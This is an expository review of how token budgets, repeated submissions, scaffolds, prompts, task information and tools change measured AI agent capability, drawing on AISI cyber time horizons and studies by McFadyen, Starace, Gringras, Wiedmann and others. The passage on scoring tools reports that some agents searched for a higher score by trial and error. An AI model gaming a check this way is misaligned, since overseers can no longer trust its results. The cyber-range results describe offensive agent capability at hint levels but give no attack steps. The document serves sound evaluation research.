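Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the agent completes 80% of the time. Horizons depend strongly on the token budget. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

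This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens used in a successful run against the time a human would need. Token use followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine the horizon.

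The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be progressing. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a news report on the analysis, gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's previous estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months, also used 2.5 million tokens but covered the period since late 2024, so the choice of period also matters.

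The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI said at the time that success rates without that cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon, which is one reason it keeps the cap for comparing models. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite. The human completion times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

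A horizon therefore needs a stated token budget and success threshold. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research measured a cyber horizon of about three hours for two models from early 2026. That figure uses a budget of 2 million tokens and a 50% success threshold, so it isn't directly comparable with either of AISI's figures.

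### Repeated submissions

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer per run raised scores on all five general benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best level reached ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro reached 90% of their gain within three or four submissions, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

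Correctness feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success, but TerminalBench agents improved sooner with it, reaching 90% of their gain by the fifth submission rather than the fourteenth.

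Even in the no-feedback condition, the scores do not represent what an unaided user would get. A run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, and only the evaluator knows which one that is. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct answer kept it.

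### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also start again from scratch. The best-of-*k* success rate for independent runs is called pass@*k*. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the unbiased estimate, which McFadyen and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues (2021), is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain no success. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A common shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which gives 0.67. Estimates made this way are too low on average.

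The formula needs at least *k* runs, and it gives zero for any task the agent never solved. That zero is weak evidence of safety, because an agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Pass@*k* usually gives every run the full budget, so ten runs can use ten times as many tokens as one. McFadyen and colleagues instead kept the total token budget fixed and compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The table shows the results alongside the gains from resubmitting within a run.

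| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback (points) | Resubmission, feedback (points) | Ten short runs instead of one long run (points) | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
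| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 5–10 million |

Short runs work well on question-and-answer benchmarks, where an agent needs few tokens to reach an answer and a fresh start may produce a different one. On tasks in a persistent computer environment, an agent must first do a substantial amount of work in each run. In The Last Ones, an extreme case, no model has completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, and splitting a budget of 100 million into ten runs would leave only 10 million for each.

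Grading errors probably inflate the HealthBench figure. A language model grades the answers, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a success. These errors don't fully cancel out under pass@10, because one generous grade among ten runs is enough for a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do cancel out, because the grader is too generous about as often as it is too harsh. This concern hardly applies to Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

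### Older and newer models

Newer models generally gain more from long runs. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its improvement per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. A small token budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one, especially on cyber tasks.

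McFadyen and colleagues broke the progress down by task, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. The oldest and newest models in the cyber data came out a year apart. Between them, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 percentage points. The solve rate on tasks within reach rose by 22 percentage points, and the number of output tokens per solution fell by about three-quarters. Part of that fall may be because the models solved different tasks. On the 27 tasks within reach of all ten models, tokens per solution fell by about 60%.

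The pattern reverses for repeated attempts. Newer models tended to gain less from ten short runs on all five general benchmarks, although each comparison covers only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one. Testing a new model with many short runs because that worked well for older models may therefore understate its capabilities.

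### Correctness feedback outside the test

An attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked, because a successful exploit gives access to a machine. Correctness feedback is therefore fairly realistic in a capture-the-flag test, where the agent often learns from the target whether it is making progress. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

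Unlimited attempts are harder to justify because repeated failures on a monitored network can lock an account or alert a defender. The networks in AISI's cyber ranges are undefended. A test with hundreds of submissions better represents an attacker who searches a private copy of software for flaws, where nobody else sees the failures.

Several candidate answers are much less useful when they can't be checked quickly, which is often the case in science. Testing a proposed laboratory procedure may take days or weeks of experiments, and someone without a laboratory may have no way to test it. In *InfoOrgBench*, using the answer key to choose the best of three runs raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the key, combining the runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and combining them by majority vote raised it by 0.5. METR cites a larger study in which the share of problems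 solved by at least one sample kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude, but common methods for picking the right sample without an automatic checker stopped improving after several hundred samples.

Language models may partly close this gap by judging their own answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that using a language model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. For a test of biological knowledge, an evaluator could report the score of the answer the selecting model picks, and give the best answer's score as an upper bound.

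## How much does the scaffold matter?

Scaffolds differ in how they divide a run between planning, acting and checking. The controlled comparisons below cover general-assistant tasks and safe behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, so they show how large scaffold effects can be but don't measure them in, for example, a cyber evaluation.

### Three scaffolds, step by step

Suppose a task comes with a spreadsheet of films and asks for the total running time of those that won a certain award.

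In a ReAct scaffold, the model works through the task in a single conversation. It searches for the list of winners, reads the results, opens the spreadsheet, adds up the times with a short program and submits the total.

A planner-actor-rater scaffold divides the work between three roles, each with its own instructions:

1. The planner reads the question and anything tried so far, then writes a short list of next steps. It has no tools and may not answer the question.
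2. The actor follows the latest plan, using the tools, and submits an answer.
3. The rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If it rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the planner revises the plan.

The rater has no answer key, so it can approve a wrong total or send back a right one.

A planner-then-executor scaffold plans only once. The model writes a detailed plan without using any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. If the plan relies on a column of running times that the spreadsheet doesn't have, the executor has to improvise.

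### A comparison on general-assistant tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared these three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, ran every model with every scaffold three times on each of 53 level 1 questions and 86 harder level 2 questions. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished without an error. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. In one departure from the plan, he left the models' reasoning mode off to control costs, so the scores may be lower than the models could reach.

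The table shows accuracy at level 2. The gap is the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
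| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The last column differs because of a software defect. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's software library could not read, and 314 runs failed, all using Claude models in one of the two structured scaffolds. The main analysis counts these runs as wrong answers, which gives Opus a gap of 14 points. Dropping them widens the gap to 28 points, the largest in the study.

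Neither figure is clearly right. The defect affected 43 of the 258 runs of Opus with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The gap is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 31 if all would have succeeded. Dropping the affected runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That probably overestimates their success rate, because the error arose in runs long enough for the scaffold to remove earlier web addresses from the conversation, and long runs tend to involve harder questions.

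The smaller gaps may be partly or wholly due to chance. Starace's confidence intervals for the gaps all exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because each gap is the best score minus the worst and so can't be negative. Comparing specific pairs of scaffolds is a better test. For GPT-5.5 at level 2, the planner-then-executor scaffold beat ReAct by 5.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 13.2, which includes zero.

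At level 1, the gap was 23 points for Haiku, 7 for Sonnet, 13 for Opus, 6 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5. Without the faulty runs, it was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model at this level, and Haiku's gap was larger than that with or without the faulty runs.

### The ReAct agents had different tools

The 28-point gap is between Opus in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Opus in ReAct, and the two agents had different tools. Starace took the ReAct agent unmodified from Inspect's collection of benchmarks. The ReAct agent had a web browser that keeps its state between calls, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. As Starace acknowledges, any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the scaffold and the tools.

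The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, and the difference between their results depended on the model. For Opus at level 2, they differed by 4 points, or by 1 point without the faulty runs, and both intervals include zero. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 also showed no clear difference at either level. Haiku did much better with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, by 23 points at level 1 and 20 at level 2. Gemini did better with the planner-then-executor scaffold at level 2, by 11 points (95% interval 4 to 19).

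So the best evidence that the scaffold itself has a large effect comes from Haiku rather than Opus. Starace did not establish why Haiku did so badly with a fixed plan. A weak model may write a poor plan and be unable to recover from it, whereas the rater gives it another chance, but the experiment did not test this.

The difference in tools may also explain some of the differences in behaviour. At level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater agents and 6.4 for planner-then-executor agents. A browser can take several calls to find what a search tool returns in one. ReAct agents also recovered from errors less often, reaching the right answer in 38% of runs with a failed tool call, compared with 57% and 51% for the structured scaffolds.

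Starace expected planning to help most on tasks with attached documents, where the order of operations matters. The results did not support this, but they are a weak test. Only 16 questions had such attachments, Haiku failed most of them, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all the level 2 questions among them with ReAct.

### More capable models

Starace's regression gave strong evidence that scaffold effects differ between models, but the effects did not shrink reliably as capability rose. He had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds because they can plan and check their own work. With the faulty runs removed, the scaffold gap at level 1 fell steadily from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. At level 2 it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest Claude model.

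Starace offers two explanations that his data can't separate. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's capability unused when the task is hard. Alternatively, Opus may have had little room to improve at level 1, where it already scored 83% with ReAct. The tools also differed, so Opus may have made better use of search than of the browser. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the weakest model was the most sensitive, which fits the original prediction. But Gemini, one of the strongest models, came next at level 2.

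No scaffold was best for every model. At level 2, using the planner-actor-rater scaffold for all five models would have understated Gemini's best result by 11 points, and using the planner-then-executor scaffold would have understated Haiku's by 20. ReAct fell furthest below the models' best results, by about 11 points on average, although this may be because it used different tools. Evaluators would therefore need to try more than one scaffold on a model to find out what it can do.

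A structured scaffold does not necessarily cost more to use. Gemini with the planner-then-executor scaffold was the most accurate combination at level 2 and also the cheapest, at about $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold was the most expensive, at $1.20, partly because some of the faulty runs used tokens before failing. These costs are estimates based on token counts and list prices, not actual bills.

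### Scaffolds and safe behaviour

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University tested whether scaffolds change how safely models behave. His four benchmarks test whether models avoid social stereotypes (BBQ), avoid common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and resist agreeing with a user's opinions (a sycophancy test). Six models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds, though only five had usable sycophancy data. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the second, a critic reviewed the model's first answer and the model could revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, answered those in separate calls and combined the answers in a final call.

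Overall, the models behaved safely 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic each changed the rate by less than a point, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual outcomes, the scaffold 0.5%, and their interaction 1.5%. The benchmark's share is large mostly because some benchmarks are harder to pass than others. For example, models answering directly passed 91% of the BBQ questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions.

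Gringras's earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), gives 0.4% for the scaffold and 19.3% for the benchmark, based on 62,808 observations. The revised paper excludes 2,696 of these, mainly because 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. Map-reduce cut the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2%, but raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. On sycophancy, it changed the average by only 0.4 points because Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

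### Lost answer options

Besides adding steps, map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of the original questions contained options, but at most 4% of the inputs at any worker position did. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to the original options.

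To find out how much this mattered, Gringras put the answer options back into every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Across the models, 85% of answers were safe with direct prompting, 68% with ordinary map-reduce and 78% with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss. The share recovered was 91% for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4.

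These percentages do not cleanly separate a format effect from a reasoning effect. The new worker prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may itself have helped, and Gringras collected these answers in a separate run. The earlier account concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", but the revised paper says that its comparisons can't divide the loss between the two effects.

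Gringras also measured the effect of answer format directly, by having five models answer 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The scores below are the percentage of safe answers, except in the last two rows, which are controls and show the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
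| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect both format and scoring method. The BBQ figure also depends on the analysis. In the earlier account, the multiple-choice score was 83.0%, so the difference was 16.2 points.

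Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, although open-ended questions raised scores on both, so a change to open-ended questions is not enough to explain the loss. A more likely cause is that workers answered fragments of a question without its options, so the final call received material that didn't match any of the options. Splitting the work had almost no effect when every call received the whole question, which supports this explanation. Three workers and a combining step gave the same number of safe or correct multiple-choice answers as a direct call (772 of 1,100), and nearly the same number of open-ended ones (837 compared with 843).

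The wording of the instructions inside a scaffold also affects scores. In a further experiment on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the same chain of four calls and changed only the wording. Neutral instructions moved each model's accuracy by less than 4 points from its direct answers. Instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Much of the loss came from models saying that the answer could not be determined when the passage gave it. On TruthfulQA, equally strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score, by up to 18.7 points. A description of a scaffold as "multi-agent" or "map-reduce" is therefore incomplete without the prompts.

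### Comparing the two studies

Starace's figure of 28 points is the range for one model on one set of tasks, while Gringras's 0.5% is a share of the variance in single outcomes across all models and benchmarks, so the two don't contradict each other.

Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when the same measure is applied to both. In Starace's level 2 results, the scaffold's main effect accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in single outcomes, or about 2% without the faulty runs. In Gringras's data, the range between the best and worst of the four configurations, averaged over benchmarks, was 6 points for Gemini and 28 for DeepSeek. Measured by this range, the scaffold mattered at least as much in the safety study as in the capability study.

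Most of Gringras's questions need no tools, and only 24% of his ReAct records contain a tool call. The small effect of ReAct in his study is therefore weak evidence about its effect on tasks that require an agent to browse the web or run commands, such as those in GAIA.

A scaffold can also make a model safer while making it less accurate. On BBQ, the critic raised the rate of correct "unknown" answers from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the passage did contain enough, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Starace's study is better evidence of how scaffolds affect dangerous capabilities, because it measures whether models complete tasks with tools. However, GAIA's tasks are harmless, and the answers to the questions he used are public.

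### Model rankings

A change of scaffold can shift every model's score without changing how the models rank. According to Starace, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Franck Ndzomga, 2026) found this pattern across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of absolute scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the rank order remained stable.

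Starace's own results agree in part. At level 2, moving from ReAct to the planner-then-executor scaffold changed scores by up to 17 points, but only the top two models, Gemini and GPT-5.5, swapped ranks. If the faulty runs are left out, however, Opus ranks third with ReAct and first with the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

Gringras also used a generalizability analysis to estimate how well a model's average safety score would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The earlier account had reported zero, with an interval from 0 to 0.75, and treated this as proof that no single safety score could be reliable. Neither interval supports such a strong claim. With only five models in the analysis, the data are compatible with both a nearly useless average and a very good one, which is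 a reason not to base a release decision on the average.

The estimate also does not show that scaffolds make scores unreliable. Differences in how models ranked across benchmarks were the largest source of variation in the analysis, at 59%. A model's score on one benchmark in one scaffold could still be highly repeatable.

Stable rankings also depend on giving every model the same scaffold. In Starace's level 2 results, Opus beat Sonnet with each of the three scaffolds, but Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold (62%) beat Opus with ReAct (56%). Comparisons between published results often mix scaffolds, and the amount of elicitation can vary even within one study. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and did less tuning for the others.

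For a dangerous capability, the absolute score usually matters more than the ranking. Starace cites *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with low elicitation and 62% with high elicitation. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model could solve half of these tasks, it would have added them after the high-elicitation result but not after the low-elicitation one.

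## How much do the prompt, the information given and the tools matter?

A change to the prompt can mean three things. In a capture-the-flag test, the evaluator might reword or reformat the prompt without changing its meaning, which leaves the task the same. They might add instructions on how to work, such as reasoning step by step or checking the answer before submitting. Or they might add information about the task, such as which program on the server has a weakness. This can leave the agent with less to find out for itself.

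### Wording

Prompt format alone had large effects on the scores of earlier language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options without changing the meaning. The accuracy gap between formats reached 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, though the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

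A format that suited one model did not always suit another, so changing the format could reverse their ranking. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. Most of these results come from checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without any reasoning beforehand. A model that reasons at length before answering may be less affected by an awkward format.

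Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks new models, found much smaller differences with gpt-oss, an open model that reasons before it answers. It tried several prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a general benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeating the same set-up produced about as much variation. But the standard error of a single pass through 198 questions is about 3 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of a few points.

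Epoch AI expects the prompt to matter more in agent evaluations. It cites SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, where switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A new scaffold usually changes the tools as well as the prompts, so these figures don't show how much the wording contributed.

Temperature had a clearer effect in one dangerous-capability test. Seah and colleagues tested two models on the public cyber benchmarks Cybench and InterCode, and found that one model's success rate fell significantly as temperature rose, while the other's did not change. The unaffected model's sampling settings also excluded improbable words, which may have limited the randomness added by a higher temperature.

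### Five factors on four scientific tasks

Wiedmann and colleagues varied five factors together, so their study can compare the effect of task information with the effects of model size and time. Their agents had to find and operate an AI model trained for one scientific field. There were four tasks, none of which tests dangerous capabilities: estimating the distances of 20 galaxies from images, answering 152 astronomy questions, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on) among 613 sequences, and predicting the structure of 300 RNA molecules.

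On three of the tasks, the specialist model does better than the language model alone, and the score is the share of that gap that the agent closes:

*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

Here *S* is the agent's result, *B* is the language model's result without an agent or specialist, and *R* is the specialist's result when the researchers ran it themselves. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the language model alone, and a score of 1 means it matched the specialist. The astronomy questions need a separate analysis because the specialist is worse at them than the language model.

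The five factors have 432 combinations of settings. The main experiment runs each combination five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs. The table shows each factor's effect as range over noise, which is the range divided by the standard deviation of repeated runs.

| Factor | Settings | DNA | Galaxies | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | None; which specialist to use; also how to load it; also a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
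| Model size | 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None; discarded after each step; kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time budget | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to verify | None; asked; must report evidence; told not to submit unless convinced | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Task information had the most influence on all three tasks, and it ranked first in at least 99% of samples when Wiedmann and colleagues resampled their runs. Agents given more information also finished sooner and cost less to run. Single results were still unreliable, because run-to-run noise accounted for 54% of the variance among genuine attempts and about 61% among all completed runs.

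On the galaxy task, nearly all of the benefit from extra information came from the full recipe. The researchers measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Agents with no extra information averaged between −0.71 and −0.43, depending on the time budget. Agents told which specialist to use and how to load it did about as badly, at −0.61 to −0.38, although fewer of their runs failed to beat a trivial guess. Every completed run with the recipe scored 0.753, the same as the specialist itself.

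The recipe included instructions for the difficult part of the task, which was preparing the images before giving them to the specialist, and a note that the reference data had already been through the same process. Task information therefore ranked first partly because of the settings chosen. A full recipe is an extreme setting, while the time budgets only ranged from 5 to 20 minutes and the three models all came from the Qwen3.5 family.

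### When extra time helps

Extra time mainly helped agents that had enough information or a strong enough model to use it. When agents knew how to load the specialist, raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes closed another 4.5% of the gap on average (95% interval 1.8 to 7.8). With less information, the average hardly changed, and with the full recipe, there was little left to gain. The largest model gained 2.5% (interval 0.0 to 4.7), while the smallest lost 6.7%, partly because some weak runs finished only under the longer limit.

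Wiedmann and colleagues also tested two models from other developers. Task information again ranked first for Step-3.7-Flash, an open model. For Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, the time budget ranked first on all three tasks, with effects of 1.59 to 1.88, compared with 0.52 to 1.68 for information. Sonnet took 3.6 steps per minute and the Qwen models took six or seven, so faster text generation does not explain the time budget's ranking.

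AISI's finding that newer models gain more from long runs is consistent with this. The 20-minute limit is also short compared with the budgets in AISI's cyber tests, so it may have stopped Sonnet before it could use the information it had. The ranking of factors for the Qwen models is therefore a poor guide to which factors would matter most in a cyber evaluation of a leading model.

### Asking for a check or providing one

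Instructions to verify the answer had the smallest effect of the five factors on all three tasks, and they barely changed what the agents did. Wiedmann and colleagues used a language model to classify the behaviour in each transcript for two open models. The agent compared its answer with reference data in 19% of runs with the weakest instructions and 22% with the strongest. In about three-quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format.

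They then gave the agents a tool that scored the current answer on request. The share of runs that included a check against reference data roughly tripled, whatever the prompt asked for, and both models scored higher on every task. On the three tasks with a gap to close, Qwen-122B closed 92.3% of it, up from 82.2%, and Step-3.7-Flash closed 88.9%, up from 86.5%. The average cost of a run rose by 40% or more on those tasks because the agents made more tool calls.

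The tool compared each answer with the reference solution, so these gains are an upper limit on what a realistic check would achieve. A real system might instead test the answer on a separate set of examples. The tool also let agents search for a better score by trial and error, much as correctness feedback between submissions does.

Wiedmann and colleagues flagged 4.4% of runs as likely cases of this. They flagged a run only if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeated calls came after it had edited files without rerunning the code. This rule would miss an agent that searched in a less obvious way. Excluding the flagged runs barely changed Qwen-122B's result but lowered Step-3.7-Flash's to 87.8%, removing almost half of its gain.

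General instructions to reason also failed to help in a cyber test. Seah and colleagues compared a standard prompt with one that asked for chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out the intermediate steps) and another that added a worked example. On InterCode, the standard prompt gave the best result for both models:

| Model | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought | Step by step, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
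| Model E | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |

The statistical analysis found no significant effect of the prompt, but it estimated one average effect across both models and both benchmarks, so it could miss an effect specific to one model on one benchmark. With ten runs of each of the 79 InterCode tasks, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of at most 2.5 points from run-to-run noise, so the drops of 5 to 6 points may be real. On the harder Cybench tasks, success rates stayed between about 8% and 11%, and neither prompt gave a clear benefit.

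These results concern instructions that leave the agent to decide what to do. Instructions that push a model towards a particular kind of answer can have larger effects, as Gringras found when he told models to review their answers aggressively for bias.

### Adding and removing tools

Removing a tool from an agent's list does not always remove the ability it provided. Seah and colleagues took away either the tool for running Python programs or the tools for running Bash commands (instructions typed into a computer's command line). Both languages remained on the machine, so agents without the Python tool started Python from the command line, and agents without the Bash tools ran commands from inside Python programs.

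Success rates fell somewhat, but the effect was again not statistically significant. Model E's success rate fell the most when it had no Bash tools, while Model F did about equally well without either. The experiment also made two changes at once, because removing the tools made the prompt inaccurate. The prompt still listed the missing tools as available, and the agents sometimes tried to call them.

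Removing the Python tool increased token use much more than the failure rate. Model E used 604 million more tokens on InterCode and Model F used 372 million more, or about 760,000 and 470,000 extra tokens per run. Seah and colleagues describe these as 13-fold and 120-fold increases, but those multiples are hard to reconcile with their other figures. A 120-fold increase implies that Model F originally used only about 3 million tokens on the whole benchmark, yet some of its individual runs reached the limit of 2.5 million. The absolute increases still suggest that losing the tool would have hurt performance more under a tighter token budget.

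An agent may also ignore a useful tool or rely on a bad one. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which six agents had the same collection of hacking tools and instructions for using them. Only the agent with GPT-5.5 visibly used dedicated tools to search for hidden pages on a website. The others mostly relied on general-purpose commands.

On the astronomy questions, a weak specialist tool hid much of the language model's ability. The model alone answered 96.7% of them correctly, while agents with access to the specialist averaged 68.5%, close to the specialist's own 67.1%. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 99.8% of runs used the specialist, even though the agents were free to ignore it. The tool that scored answers on request helped little, and both models that had it still reached only about 72%. An evaluator who adds a specialist tool should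 therefore also test the agent without it.

When agents almost always fail, a comparison of tools or input formats is unlikely to detect a difference. *HackWorld* (2025) tested six models that operate a computer through its screen on 36 web-hacking challenges. The average success rate was 3.24% (7 of 216 attempts) with plain screenshots, the same with an added text description of the screen, and 2.78% (6 of 216) with numbered marks on the parts of the screen the agent could use. *HackWorld* suggests that the marks may lose important context, but a difference of one success is too small to support that.

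### Hints in cyber and autonomy tests

Hints have large effects in dangerous-capability tests. Liu and colleagues gave agents three levels of information on two kinds of task. In web exploitation, the agent attacks a website from outside. In post-exploitation, it already has an entry point to a network and tries to take over more of its machines. The table shows what the agent learned at each level and the average success rate over three attempts for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models.

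| | Web exploitation | Post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Address of the website | Address of the entry point |
| Level 1 adds | Which pages are vulnerable | Map of the internal network |
| Level 2 adds | Type of each vulnerability | Specific known weaknesses and other hints |
| Success at level 0 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Success at level 2 | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Comparing the levels also shows that finding the right page was a major obstacle on the websites. Most agents improved substantially, by up to 22 points, when they learned which pages were vulnerable. Learning the type of vulnerability added less. Other results also point to this obstacle, as GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away.

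A map of the network did little to help several agents, because they still had to work out which machines to attack and how to move between them. Telling agents about specific weaknesses helped more clearly.

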